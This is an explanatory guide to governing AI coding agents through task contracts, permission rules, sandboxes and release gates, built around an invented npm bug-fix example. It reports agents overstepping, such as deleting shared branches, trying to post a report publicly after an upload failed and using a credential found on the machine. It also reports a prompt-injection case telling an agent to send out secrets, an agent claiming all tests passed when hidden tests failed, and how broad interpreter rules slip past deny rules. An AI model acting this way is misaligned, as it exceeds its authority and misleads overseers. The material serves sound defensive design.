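# Governing AI agent workflows: task contracts, permissions, sandboxes and release gates

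## How agent workflows run and where they can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and using tools to complete a task over several steps. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and edit files, run commands, search the web and send finished changes to code-hosting services. A single request can set off hundreds of these actions, and people now review few of them individually. In August 2026, a second model replaced the user as the default reviewer of Claude Code's actions on individual and team subscriptions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

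Someone still has to decide what an agent may do and what may leave the machine it works on. Four controls serve that purpose: the task contract, the permission scope, the sandbox and the release gate. Each addresses a weak point in how agents run.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Whatever an agent does to a computer, ordinary software around the model does on its behalf; engineers call this software the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in OpenAI's product:

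1. The harness assembles a prompt, the text from which the model works. The prompt holds general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the limits on the agent, the contents of any rules file (a text file such as AGENTS.md that tells agents how to behave in a given project) and the user's request.
2. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request that the harness carry out one action, such as running a command or editing a file.
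3. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call.

Before the model's request is executed, the harness can compare it with a list of rules, show it to a person or pass it to another model. Most control over single actions depends on this gap between request and execution.

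The loop also combines text from very different sources. The user's request, the rules file and any web page the agent has fetched all reach the model as one sequence of text. Codex marks messages in the prompt with roles that indicate how much weight the model should give them, with the system's instructions ranking above the user's, but these roles only guide the model and do not isolate the messages from one another.

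In a long run, the prompt can grow longer than the model can take in. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter list of items, as Bolin explains. The prompt at the end of a run may therefore differ from the trajectory, the whole sequence of the agent's actions and observations, so anyone checking the work afterwards needs a separate record.

### What CLI agents and cloud agents can reach

A command-line interface (CLI) agent runs in a terminal on the user's own machine. Claude Code, for example, can help with anything a user can do from the command line, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. This broad access makes such an agent useful but also risky. Unless something limits it, the agent can reach every file in the user's account, every network address the machine can reach, and the stored passwords, keys and tokens that prove the user's identity to other services. A developer's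 laptop usually holds far more of these credentials than any one task needs.

A cloud agent runs in a container or virtual machine that a vendor or employer manages. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this setup for the cloud version of Codex. The container has no access to the user's machine or to unrelated data. During a setup phase, it can use the network to install the software the project needs. Codex removes any configured secrets from the container before the agent starts work. The agent then works offline by default.

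CLI agents can have limits too, but the defaults vary. On a user's machine, Codex starts with no network access and can write only inside the active workspace. Claude Code's equivalent boundary is off until the user turns it on, according to UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing*. In general, a CLI agent starts with full access, which the user can then restrict, while a cloud agent starts with a copy of the project and the user adds what is missing. Giving a cloud agent open internet access and powerful credentials removes much of this difference.

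Isolating an agent's machine does not limit what the agent can do elsewhere with its credentials. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Sandboxing the agent's own files would not have protected those jobs, but a reviewing model flagged the commands before they ran.

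### The package example

Take an invented case. The maintainer of an open-source JavaScript package learns that it misreads certain dates. The maintainer asks an agent to fix the bug, and the fixed version is to go out on npm, the public registry from which programmers download such packages. The work runs as follows:

1. The maintainer starts the agent in the package's repository, the project folder together with its recorded history, and makes the request.
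2. The agent reads the public bug report, the date-parsing code and the rules file.
3. The agent installs the other packages on which the project depends. This takes network access and brings other people's code onto the machine.
4. The agent writes a test that reproduces the bug, edits the parser and runs the tests until they pass.
5. The agent saves the change on a separate branch, a parallel line of the project's history, and opens a public pull request, which shows a proposed change for review.
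6. A reviewer accepts the pull request and merges it into the main version.
7. The agent or a person raises the version number, builds the package and uploads it to npm with a credential that npm accepts for that package.
8. Other people's projects install the new version, in many cases automatically.

OpenAI recommends parts of this routine for any work with Codex: a separate branch, frequent saved steps that the user can roll back, targeted tests and a review of the changes before anyone accepts them.

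After the tests pass, the maintainer can still easily discard the agent's edits. The pull request is the first publication, meaning a step that makes output available beyond the workspace. The upload to npm is harder to undo, because withdrawing a release does not remove the copies that others have already installed. Editing the parser requires no credential, the pull request requires one for the code-sharing service, and the release requires one for npm. A CLI agent on the maintainer's laptop may have access to both credentials from the start.

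### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager help, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. It illustrates the danger with cases adapted from an internal incident log.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal but takes actions towards it that the user would not approve. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete a group of them, although the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. In another case, which Anthropic reported in August, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report to a public code-sharing site. The reviewing model blocked the action. Such behaviour is hard to catch because it involves no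 hostile reasoning and each step looks like sensible problem-solving. In the package example, an agent might fix the date bug and then upgrade every dependency before the release without being asked.

In an honest mistake, the agent has its facts wrong, typically about how far an action's effects extend. It may mistake a shared resource for a test copy. A user at Anthropic told an agent "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without confirming that it belonged to the user. In an npm release, the equivalent would be building from the wrong branch and including someone's unfinished work.

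Prompt injection means planting instructions in content the agent reads, in order to divert it from the user's task. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's stored secrets to a web address. The user did not ask for this, but the instruction arrives in the same prompt as the user's request. In the package example, the bug report is an obvious place for such text, since anyone can write one and the agent has to read it.

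The success rate of injection attacks varies widely between systems and settings. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each on versions of Claude Code and Codex available in July 2026. With a second model reviewing actions, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models; without that review, the average success rate was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, and the evaluation left out the safeguards in both vendors' own browser tools. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer, which could change the results. Testing a fixed set of attacks also cannot show that an attacker who studies a particular system will fail.

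Finally, a model can be misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluated every model for misalignment before release. This statement rests on the company's own evaluations and covers only the models it had by then.

Anthropic's engineers argue that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. The advantage is that nobody needs to establish why the agent requested an action before stopping it. But whoever blocks it must still recognise that the user did not want it, and the same command can be right in one session and wrong in another. Deleting twenty branches is fine if the user named those twenty. Blocking therefore requires some record of what the user authorised.

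### Three older ideas from computer security

Computer scientists faced versions of these problems long before language models, when many users began to share one machine. Three of their ideas appear in current tools.

The first is least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) listed among eight design principles that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that having fewer privileged programs reduces unintended interactions between them and leaves fewer to audit when someone suspects misuse. In the package example, an agent editing the parser should therefore not hold the npm credential. The principle is harder to apply to agents than to the programs of 1975. A payroll program does the same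 job every month, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so whoever sets its privileges has to predict what it will need.

Least privilege does not settle what happens when a program legitimately has permissions that its user lacks. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned that file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in the directory, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

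Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, its user and its operators, and no way to express which one it was using. Adding rules made matters worse; by his last count, the conditions for opening a file took fourteen logical operators. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a particular file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a file name alone would grant no access.

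An agent that reads a stranger's bug report while holding the maintainer's credentials is in much the same position as the compiler in "The Confused Deputy". If the report contains planted instructions, the agent can carry out the stranger's intentions with the maintainer's authority. The agent's case is arguably worse, because the compiler took only code and a file name from its user, while an agent takes in ordinary language, in which data and instructions look alike.

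Separation of duties divides the power to complete a sensitive act among more than one party. Saltzer and Schroeder called a version of it "separation of privilege" and credited the observation to Roger Needham. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Businesses apply the same idea to accounts and stock. University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* presents David Clark and David Wilson's argument that most commercial systems need accurate records more than secret ones, and that dividing functions between people is an important way to protect those records. In the package example, the agent that wrote the fix could not release it alone. This protection works only to the extent that the parties judge independently.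 If a maintainer approves every release without reading it, the agent can in effect release its own work.

### Enforced limits, instructions and the four controls

A maintainer can write "never publish without asking" in a rules file, or can keep the npm credential out of the agent's reach. The written rule works only if the model follows it. Withholding the credential is an enforced limit, which holds even if the model misunderstands the task or a planted instruction redirects it. Anthropic makes this distinction in its documentation, where text in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's rules file, shapes what Claude tries to do, and the surrounding software determines what it is allowed to do.

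Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in a footnote that safeguards a user can deliberately bypass are very useful for preventing mistakes but have little value as protection. By that standard, a rules file is worth having, since overeager help and honest mistakes are common, but it is a poor defence against injection. Enforcement also has gaps, because a mechanism can stop only the actions it checks. For example, Bolin notes that Codex's own sandbox covers the tool it uses to run commands, while tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

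The four controls differ in the moment at which they act:

- The task contract acts before the work: it is a statement, fixed before the agent starts, of what the agent is to deliver, what it may use, what counts as success and when it must stop.
- The permission scope acts at each action: it is the set of actions and resources that the agent's rules and credentials allow it, with doubtful cases going to a person through an approval prompt or to a second model through classifier review.
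- The sandbox acts around the whole run: it is a boundary that the operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces on the files and network addresses a process can reach.
- The release gate acts before publication: it is a checkpoint that the agent's output must pass before it reaches anyone outside the workspace, and that the agent cannot pass on its own authority.

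## Task contracts: stating what the agent is to do, and whether that binds it

The maintainer in the package example could start the agent with "Fix the date-parsing bug, please." That request leaves open which files the agent may change, how long it may work, what counts as fixed and whether it should publish the result. A task contract settles these points before work starts.

The agent usually receives the contract in its prompt, but the harness may shorten the prompt during a long run. The contract's terms must stay fixed, so the maintainer should keep a separate copy for whoever compares the result with them. A contract contains only the terms for a single task, such as "change only the date parser". Instructions that apply to every task in the repository, such as "use two-space indentation", belong in a rules file.

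A permission, unlike a contract, is an enforced limit, and many written rules are not enforced. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected security rules from 481 public CLAUDE.md files and compared them with the controls that Claude Code documents. About 4 to 16 percent of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close a match Yan required. The method identified about two thirds of the eligible rules, so the figures describe only those. A developer who adds a rule to the file is not told whether any control will enforce it.

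### Contracts that set budgets

Two papers from 2026 give formal definitions of a contract for agents. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, are mainly concerned with runaway costs. They describe a research system from late 2025 in which two of four agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill for model use came to $47,000. Their contract has seven parts:

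C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

- **I** is the input specification: the format and validity rules for what the agent receives. A code-review agent might take a repository name and a pull request number.
- **O** is the output specification: the format of the deliverable and a minimum quality, such as identifying 80 percent of issues correctly.
- **S** is the set of permitted skills, including tools and fields of knowledge. An agent with a contract for data analysis may not call a payment service, even if it could reach one.
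- **R** is a set of resource budgets, for example 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5 in external costs.
- **T** is the start time and the permitted duration.
- **Φ** is the set of success criteria. Each criterion φᵢ is a measurable condition with a weight wᵢ.
- **Ψ** is the set of termination conditions: events that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded, such as an empty budget, the end of the permitted time, a cancellation or an error from which the agent cannot recover.

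The agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it has met add up to at least a threshold θ:

Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ

Here 1[φᵢ] equals 1 if condition φᵢ holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the maintainer gives a weight of 0.5 to passing the tests, 0.3 to leaving other files alone and 0.2 to adding a changelog entry, with a threshold of 0.7. An agent that passes the tests and adds the entry scores 0.7 and fulfils the contract, even if it has changed other files. A threshold of 0.8 would prevent this. In general, the maintainer should set the weights and threshold so that an agent cannot fulfil the contract without meeting every essential condition.

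An agent can't use leftover budget from one resource to get more of another. The contract ends as soon as cᵢ ≥ bᵢ for any resource i, where cᵢ is the amount used and bᵢ is the budget. If the budget allows ten rounds, the agent has to stop after the tenth, even if it has most of its tokens left.

An active contract ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated (a resource ran out), expired (time ran out) or terminated (someone cancelled it). A reviewer can see from the state why the work stopped, without relying on the agent's own account. If the agent hands parts of the work to other agents, their combined budgets must not exceed its own.

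Ye and Tan enforce these limits in two ways. They include the remaining budget in the prompt, which helps the agent plan, though the agent can ignore it. They also run a monitor outside the model that counts consumption after each action and halts the run at the limit. Because the monitor can count a model call's consumption only once the call has finished, a single large call can overshoot the limit. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. Anyone with a firm ceiling should therefore set the budget some way below it.

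The main experiment used 70 programming problems. One agent wrote a program, and another ran tests on it and either approved it or sent it back. The pair attempted each problem once under a contract, with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract reduced average use by 90 percent, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate also fell, from 60.0 to 52.9 percent, or five fewer problems solved. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test this small cannot rule out a real loss.

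Token use also varied widely between runs. The reported variance implies a standard deviation of about 73,000 tokens without a contract, roughly twice the mean, so a few runaway runs probably account for much of the reduction. This is good evidence that contracts cut off runaway runs, but weaker evidence that they reduce token use in ordinary ones.

The three smaller experiments point the same way:

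- In a three-agent research pipeline, the budgets handed out never exceeded the total in 50 trials. Quality varied 26.7 times less under contract, but only 1.4 times less once Ye and Tan left out a single failed run.
- On 50 logic puzzles, the success rate was 70 percent under the tightest contract and 86 percent under the loosest.
- In 24 crisis-communication exercises, contracts saved 23 percent of tokens with no significant change in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own work and never submitted anything.

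All four experiments used Gemini 2.5 models, which are well behind current ones. They measured cost and quality, and none tested whether an agent that could do damage would keep to the terms of its contract.

### Contracts that define acceptable outcomes

A budget tells an agent when to stop, but gives it little guidance on what to do when it cannot finish the work properly. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, addresses this by adapting Design by Contract, a method that Bertrand Meyer developed for ordinary software. In Meyer's method, each part of a program comes with conditions that must hold before it runs, after it runs and throughout. Those conditions assume that the same input always gives the same output, which is not true of a language model. Song's behavior contract therefore applies to the agent's whole trajectory:

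b = (C, I, A, V, G)

- **C** is the context and preconditions: the authority of the person or program making the request, the state of the session and the evidence the agent needs.
- **I** is the input domain: the request, event or delegated subtask that sets the agent to work.
- **A** is the class of acceptable outcomes. Any member of the class satisfies the contract, and the class can include a justified refusal to reach a conclusion or a referral to a person.
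- **V** is the verdict, a procedure that grades the trajectory. It combines fixed checks in code with grades from a model, which experts' judgements serve to calibrate. The result is pass, fail or indeterminate, and for a safety rule an indeterminate result counts as a failure.
- **G** is the operating envelope: limits on time, tokens, tool calls and cost, together with absolute prohibitions.

A trajectory satisfies the contract if the preconditions hold, both kinds of check pass and the agent stays within every limit.

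The class A allows an agent to stop early and still fulfil its contract. Song distinguishes three ways to do this. The agent *clarifies* an ambiguous request by asking the person who made it. It *abstains* when evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, and reports the problem instead of guessing. It *escalates* when the decision belongs to an accountable person. In the package example, the agent would clarify if the bug report could refer to either of two functions, abstain if it could not reproduce the bug, and escalate if the fix would break other people's programs.

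To abstain properly, an agent must distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed. Suppose it searches for other packages that rely on the old behaviour and the search service times out. The agent still doesn't know whether any such packages exist, so it would be wrong to report that there are none. Under Song's contract, it must name the missing evidence.

Song's template gives every rule a permanent identifier, so that tests and records can refer to it even after the software changes. It also requires repeated trials, because an agent that obeys a rule once may break it the next time. A test case passes only if all of its three to five trials succeed, and for safety rules every case must pass. This standard is demanding, since an agent that obeys a rule 95 percent of the time will pass five independent trials only about 77 percent of the time.

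There is much less evidence for this method than for budgets. Song ran one test, on a small conventional program that divided electricity demand among data centres and used no language model. A version without the contract treated a missing record as zero capacity and reported an unsupported shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version written to the contract reported insufficient evidence and named the missing site. The result shows why the rule is worth having, but the test did not examine whether a language model would follow it.

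Another example in the paper uses figures that Song says are invented. A change to an agent's prompt raises its overall score but lets three product reviews containing personal data be published. Checking each rule separately catches the breach, which the average hides just as a weighted sum can hide an out-of-scope edit.

### A one-page contract for the package example

Song recommends two contracts for coding agents, one for the agent's conduct and one for the software it produces. For a small bug, a single page can cover both. Suppose that the package reads "2026-03-01" as midnight in Greenwich, so that a computer in New York shows 28 February. The maintainer might write the following, with budgets to suit the project:

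| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Problem | On a computer set to New York time, `parseDate("2026-03-01")` gives 28 February. It must give 1 March in every time zone. |
| Deliverables | A corrected parser, a new test that reproduces the bug, a changelog entry and one pull request from the branch `fix-date-only`. |
| Files in scope | The agent may read the whole repository. It may change only `src/parse-date.js`, `test/date-only.test.js` and `CHANGELOG.md`. |
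| Tools | Editing files, running tests, installing the dependency versions that the project already lists, and opening the pull request once the success checks pass. |
| Budgets | 60 minutes, 400,000 tokens and 10 rounds of editing and testing. Reaching any one limit ends the work. |
| Success | (1) The new test fails on the old parser and passes on the new one. (2) Every existing test passes without edits. (3) The maintainer's own test, which the agent cannot read, passes. (4) No file outside the list has changed. All four must hold. |
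| Stop conditions | A budget runs out, the bug does not reproduce, the fix needs a file outside the list, a tool or service refuses access, or the maintainer cancels. The agent then reports what it did and what remains. |
| Questions for the maintainer | What to do if an existing test depends on the old result, if the fix would change how the package reads dates with a time attached, or if the rules file contradicts this contract. |
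| Outside the task | Merging, changing the version number, publishing to npm, upgrading dependencies, and carrying out requests that appear in the bug report. |

The page's budgets come from Ye and Tan, and its questions come from Song. The success clause doesn't weight its four conditions, because the maintainer would reject a fix that failed any of them. The stop conditions give the agent a legitimate way to finish without a fix. If it could succeed only by delivering one, it would have a reason to interpret the other terms loosely.

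The maintainer should keep the master copy where the agent cannot edit it. Similarly, Song absolutely forbids a program that improves an agent from changing the criteria by which others judge its work.

### Checking one success criterion by machine

Some of these terms need judgement, but a short program can check all four success conditions. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 233 tasks for testing agents, shows the general form of such a check. Each task has an "artifact contract", a list of file paths with a yes-or-no test for each file. The program scores each file 1 if it exists and passes its test and 0 otherwise, then multiplies the scores, so one missing or invalid file makes the product 0.

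For the first success condition in the package contract, a file's existence is not enough, because the agent could write a test that passes on any parser. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, faced the same problem when they generated tests for their own study. They required each new test to fail on the original code and pass on the corrected code. If R is the original repository, X the agent's change to the parser and t the new test, the condition is:

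t fails on R, and t passes on R with X applied

The check runs in four steps:

1. A program outside the agent's control makes a clean copy of the repository as it stood before the work began and sets the time zone to New York.
2. The program adds the new test, but not the new parser, and runs the test. The test must fail, and it must fail because it received 28 February where it expected 1 March. A test that crashes for some other reason does not count.
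3. The program adds the new parser and runs the same test again. This time the test must pass.
4. The program records 1 if both results were as required and 0 if either was not, and saves the output for the reviewer.

On a computer set to Greenwich time, the old parser would give the right date, so the test would pass at step 2. The check would then correctly reject the test because it had not reproduced the bug.

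A model used as a judge can be less reliable. Liu and colleagues found that their judge sometimes gave credit for empty outputs or for runs in which the agent had done nothing of substance. They sent suspicious scores, along with the run records, to a judge from a different model family, and removed 143 positive scores that the evidence did not support. Such errors were uncommon in a benchmark of 9,218 runs, but a user would have mistaken each of those 143 runs for a success.

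An automated check covers only the condition it tests. A parser that returned 1 March for every input would satisfy the first condition, because the test uses only one date. The existing tests should catch that, and the maintainer's private test guards against subtler cases in which the agent has misunderstood the task and written a test to match.

### Where the terms run out

No contract can cover every situation. Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete, and Ye and Tan use the idea to separate the criteria for success from the agent's method. The maintainer specifies the result and lets the agent choose how to reach it, since an agent that needed instructions for every step would save little work.

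Each term added to a task contract settles one case but introduces words that need interpreting in others. An agent at Anthropic, asked to "clean up old branches", started deleting branches on a shared server. A contract could limit the task to branches on the user's own machine, but it would still have to define "old". If "old" means unchanged for a year, the agent may delete a stable release that customers still use. If it means merged into the main version, abandoned experiments will remain. The user could add an exception for releases, but would then need to say how the agent can recognise one.

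An agent fills such gaps with its own assumptions, and Song points out that nobody reviews them until one fails. The questions clause may therefore be more useful than further detail. Before deleting anything, the agent could show the user the list of branches it considers old, since checking twenty names is easier than writing a definition that covers every branch.

Terms can also conflict, as Dhuri (2026) found by accident in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* while testing how a 278-word rules file affects four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on small web applications with and without the file. Dhuri scored the results with hidden tests, written from the task descriptions before any agent ran.

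One line of the file required agents to protect any operation a caller might repeat, such as a payment, by requiring a key that identifies the request. Another required them to implement exactly what each task asked. The tasks did not mention keys. Three of the agents followed the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI followed the rule about keys, and its score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0 percent without the file to 67.7 percent with it. The hidden tests never supplied a key, so Codex's software rejected their requests.

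In 11 of its 36 steps under the rules file, Codex reported that it had finished and every test passed, although its software failed more than half of the hidden tests. The tests that passed were ones Codex had written to fit its own reading of the rules. Dhuri accepts that this reading was defensible, particularly because another line required agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, but the hidden tests followed Dhuri's reading. The loss came from six of twelve repositories, and later steps inherited mistakes from earlier ones, so the figure does not show how often Codex would make the same choice. Codex scored 100 percent with a neutral file of about the same length, which suggests that the wording of the rules caused the loss.

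One sentence stating whether documentation or code takes precedence can settle many conflicts between them in advance. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, studied rules files that no longer matched the surrounding code. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in most choices. When Xu and Wu added a sentence saying that existing code takes precedence if the two disagree, the agents followed the code in about nine out of ten choices across 40 projects, and none rewrote existing code to match the file.

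Under the package contract, the maintainer resolves any conflict between the contract and the rules file. This is safer than a fixed order of precedence when a wrong choice would have serious consequences, but it works only if the agent notices the conflict and the maintainer is available to answer.

### Whether written terms hold an agent back

Dhuri mainly wanted to know how a rules file affects an agent that could cross a boundary. Dhuri pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis code before the main run. The study tested three of the agents on four kinds of boundary: a service that refused a request, a destructive shortcut, an instruction planted in material the agent had to read, and a recommendation to install an invented package. For these tests, the rules file included an extra line about the boundary being tested. Approval prompts were off so that they could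 not affect the result.

At three of the boundaries, a gate between the agent and a simulated service checked each request against a fixed list, without using a model, and blocked any request the list prohibited. In 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked them all.

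The difference between three attempts and two is very weak evidence about the file's effect. Dhuri planned to run the agents both with and without the gate, but a script error left the gate on at these three boundaries in every run with the rules file and every run with no file. These runs therefore did not test the file's effect on actual crossings there. The fourth boundary, the invented package, had no gate, and no agent added the package with or without the file.

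The study has other limits that are just as important. One person wrote the rules file, designed the tasks and scored the results. Each combination of agent, task and condition ran only once. Each boundary had 15 runs per condition, fewer than the 20 Dhuri had set as the minimum for a verdict. The applications had only about 60 to 125 lines of code. The main measure was the number of certain kinds of bug, which was zero with or without the file, so it could not have shown a benefit.

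Two smaller findings bear on how much a contract can rely on the agent's cooperation. Without the file, OpenCode used a credential it had found but not been given for the task in all five runs of one test. With a rule against this, no such credential reached the service in five runs, though the gate blocked one attempt. The rule may well have changed the agent's behaviour, but it did not stop every attempt.

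The rules told the agents to get a person's confirmation before a destructive action. The agents asked for it in 8 of 15 runs with the file and 11 of 15 without it. That is too few runs to show that the file discouraged asking, but the results provide no evidence that a written requirement to ask makes agents ask more often.

A term also has no effect unless it reaches the model. Dhuri cites work by Yang, He and Zhou on open-source projects that publish rules for contributions made with AI. Without a reminder, agents opened the rules file in 12 of 347 runs. A maintainer should therefore put the contract in the prompt rather than rely on the agent to look for it.

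In the larger study, Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether rules files help agents solve ordinary programming tasks. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and on 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had already written such files. On the 138 tasks, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.21). Files written by the agents lowered the success rate slightly on both sets, again not significantly, and raised the cost by 20 to 23 percent.

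Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents generally follow the instructions in rules files, but that following them takes extra work and does not reliably lead to a correct solution. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. With the files, agents also ran more tests and read more of the code. Each agent attempted each task only once, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. Other studies have found that rules files improve success or reduce cost.

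### What clear terms are still good for

A contract may be worth writing even if the agent can break it. A clear term can help prevent overeager help and honest mistakes because it gives the agent information it would otherwise lack. The uv figures and Xu and Wu's single sentence both show that a few words can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. The package contract's ban on upgrading dependencies should have a similar effect on an agent that would otherwise have upgraded them to be helpful.

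This benefit depends on keeping the terms accurate. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) cites a survey by Treude and Baltes that flagged possibly outdated references to code in the rules files of 23 percent of 356 repositories. The paper also reports a bug-fixing test in which an agent needed one call to verify its work when the relevant instruction was correct and two when it was missing. The correct instruction saved only one call, which has to be weighed against the harm an outdated one can do. A contract written for a single task carries less of this risk because it has little time to go out of date.

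Clear terms also give a reviewer something to compare the work with. In Song's method, a person who was not present can compare the contract, which records what should have happened, with the trajectory, which records what did, and find where they differ. In the Codex results, the agent reported in its final message that the work was complete and all tests had passed, but tests fixed in advance showed that the software did something the task had not asked for. If the maintainer's agent edits a fourth file, the reviewer can see that the edit was outside the agreed scope without having to decide whether it was reasonable.

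When an agent's work fails a check, the contract may be at fault, as it arguably was when Dhuri's rules file asked for two incompatible things. Contracts also take time to write, and a single sentence may be enough for a trivial edit that the user will read in full. Song suggests starting with one contract for one decision that has serious consequences, and testing it in 8 to 20 situations.

When a term is too important to rely on the agent's cooperation, the maintainer can try to have software enforce it. Dhuri cites ContextCov, a system that converts the rules in AGENTS.md into checks that run outside the model. Compliance reached 88.3 percent with these checks, compared with 67.0 percent when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. In the package contract, a monitor can enforce the budgets, and permission rules can cover the lists of files and tools. But the duty to ask when the fix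 would affect other dates still depends on the agent recognising that it would.

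## Permission scopes: which actions and credentials the agent has

The package contract excludes publishing to npm, but an agent that misreads the contract can still run the upload command. Whether the upload succeeds depends on the agent's permission scope, which has two layers. The first is the list of rules the harness applies to tool calls. The second is the rights the agent's credentials give it in other systems, such as npm, a code-hosting service or a cloud provider.

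The two layers work independently. npm accepts any upload with a valid credential and does not check the rules on the maintainer's laptop. If a command gets past those rules, only the credential's limits restrict what it can do.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets a matching tool call run without approval, an ask rule requires approval first, and a deny rule blocks the call. Each rule names a tool and can add a pattern. For example, `Bash(npm test *)` covers commands beginning with `npm test` that the agent runs through the Bash shell.

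Anthropic's permission system checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match decides the outcome, however specific the other rules are. If the maintainer denies `npm *` and allows `npm test`, the agent cannot run the tests, because the deny rule matches first. To let the tests run, the maintainer would have to replace that rule with narrower deny rules, such as `npm publish *`. This order prevents a careless allow rule from overriding a deny rule, but it makes exceptions awkward to write.

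Codex uses prefix rules, which assign a decision to any command that begins with specified words. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example that allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which only display pull requests, but does not cover `gh pr create`, which opens one. When several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision, with "forbidden" overriding "prompt" and "prompt" overriding "allow". An "allow" decision also runs the command outside the sandbox, so one broad rule can remove both the approval prompt and the sandbox.

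If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the agent's mode. Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user about most such actions, and auto mode sends them to a second model. The bypassPermissions mode skips the prompts but still enforces deny rules.

### Why permission to run Python permits nearly everything

Claude Code's permission rules for commands match the text of the command. Claude Code splits combined commands and checks each part, so permission to run `npm test` does not cover another command joined to it. But there is more than one way to start a program, and Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers only the form of the command that Claude usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program.

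The harness also cannot determine from a command's text what the program will do. A rule against reading a secrets file covers Claude's own file tools and familiar commands such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself.

The rule `Bash(python:*)` allows nearly everything, because the harness checks only that a command begins with `python`, and Python runs whatever code it receives. A single Python command can delete a directory, send a file to a web server or start another program. A rule for `node`, which runs JavaScript, has the same effect.

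Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It also reports that 5 percent allowed any command and another 43 percent had interpreter rules that were nearly as broad. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all active users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of those who had written a rule, in which case about half did.

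Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed, and that 62 percent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62 percent figure combines very different choices, since clicking "don't ask again" for `npm test` grants far less permission than turning off every prompt. Anthropic published these numbers to support making auto mode the default. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to let it run arbitrary code, and restores them when the user switches to another mode.

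### Rules that a request cannot lift

Most rules give way when the user wants them to, and some should not. In auto mode, the reviewing model works through written rules in four steps, which Anthropic documents:

1. A hard deny blocks the action, whatever the user has asked for.
2. A soft deny blocks a destructive action unless one of the next two steps lifts it.
3. An allow entry makes an exception to a soft deny.
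4. An explicit request from the user lifts any soft deny that remains.

The request in step 4 must describe the exact action. "Force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

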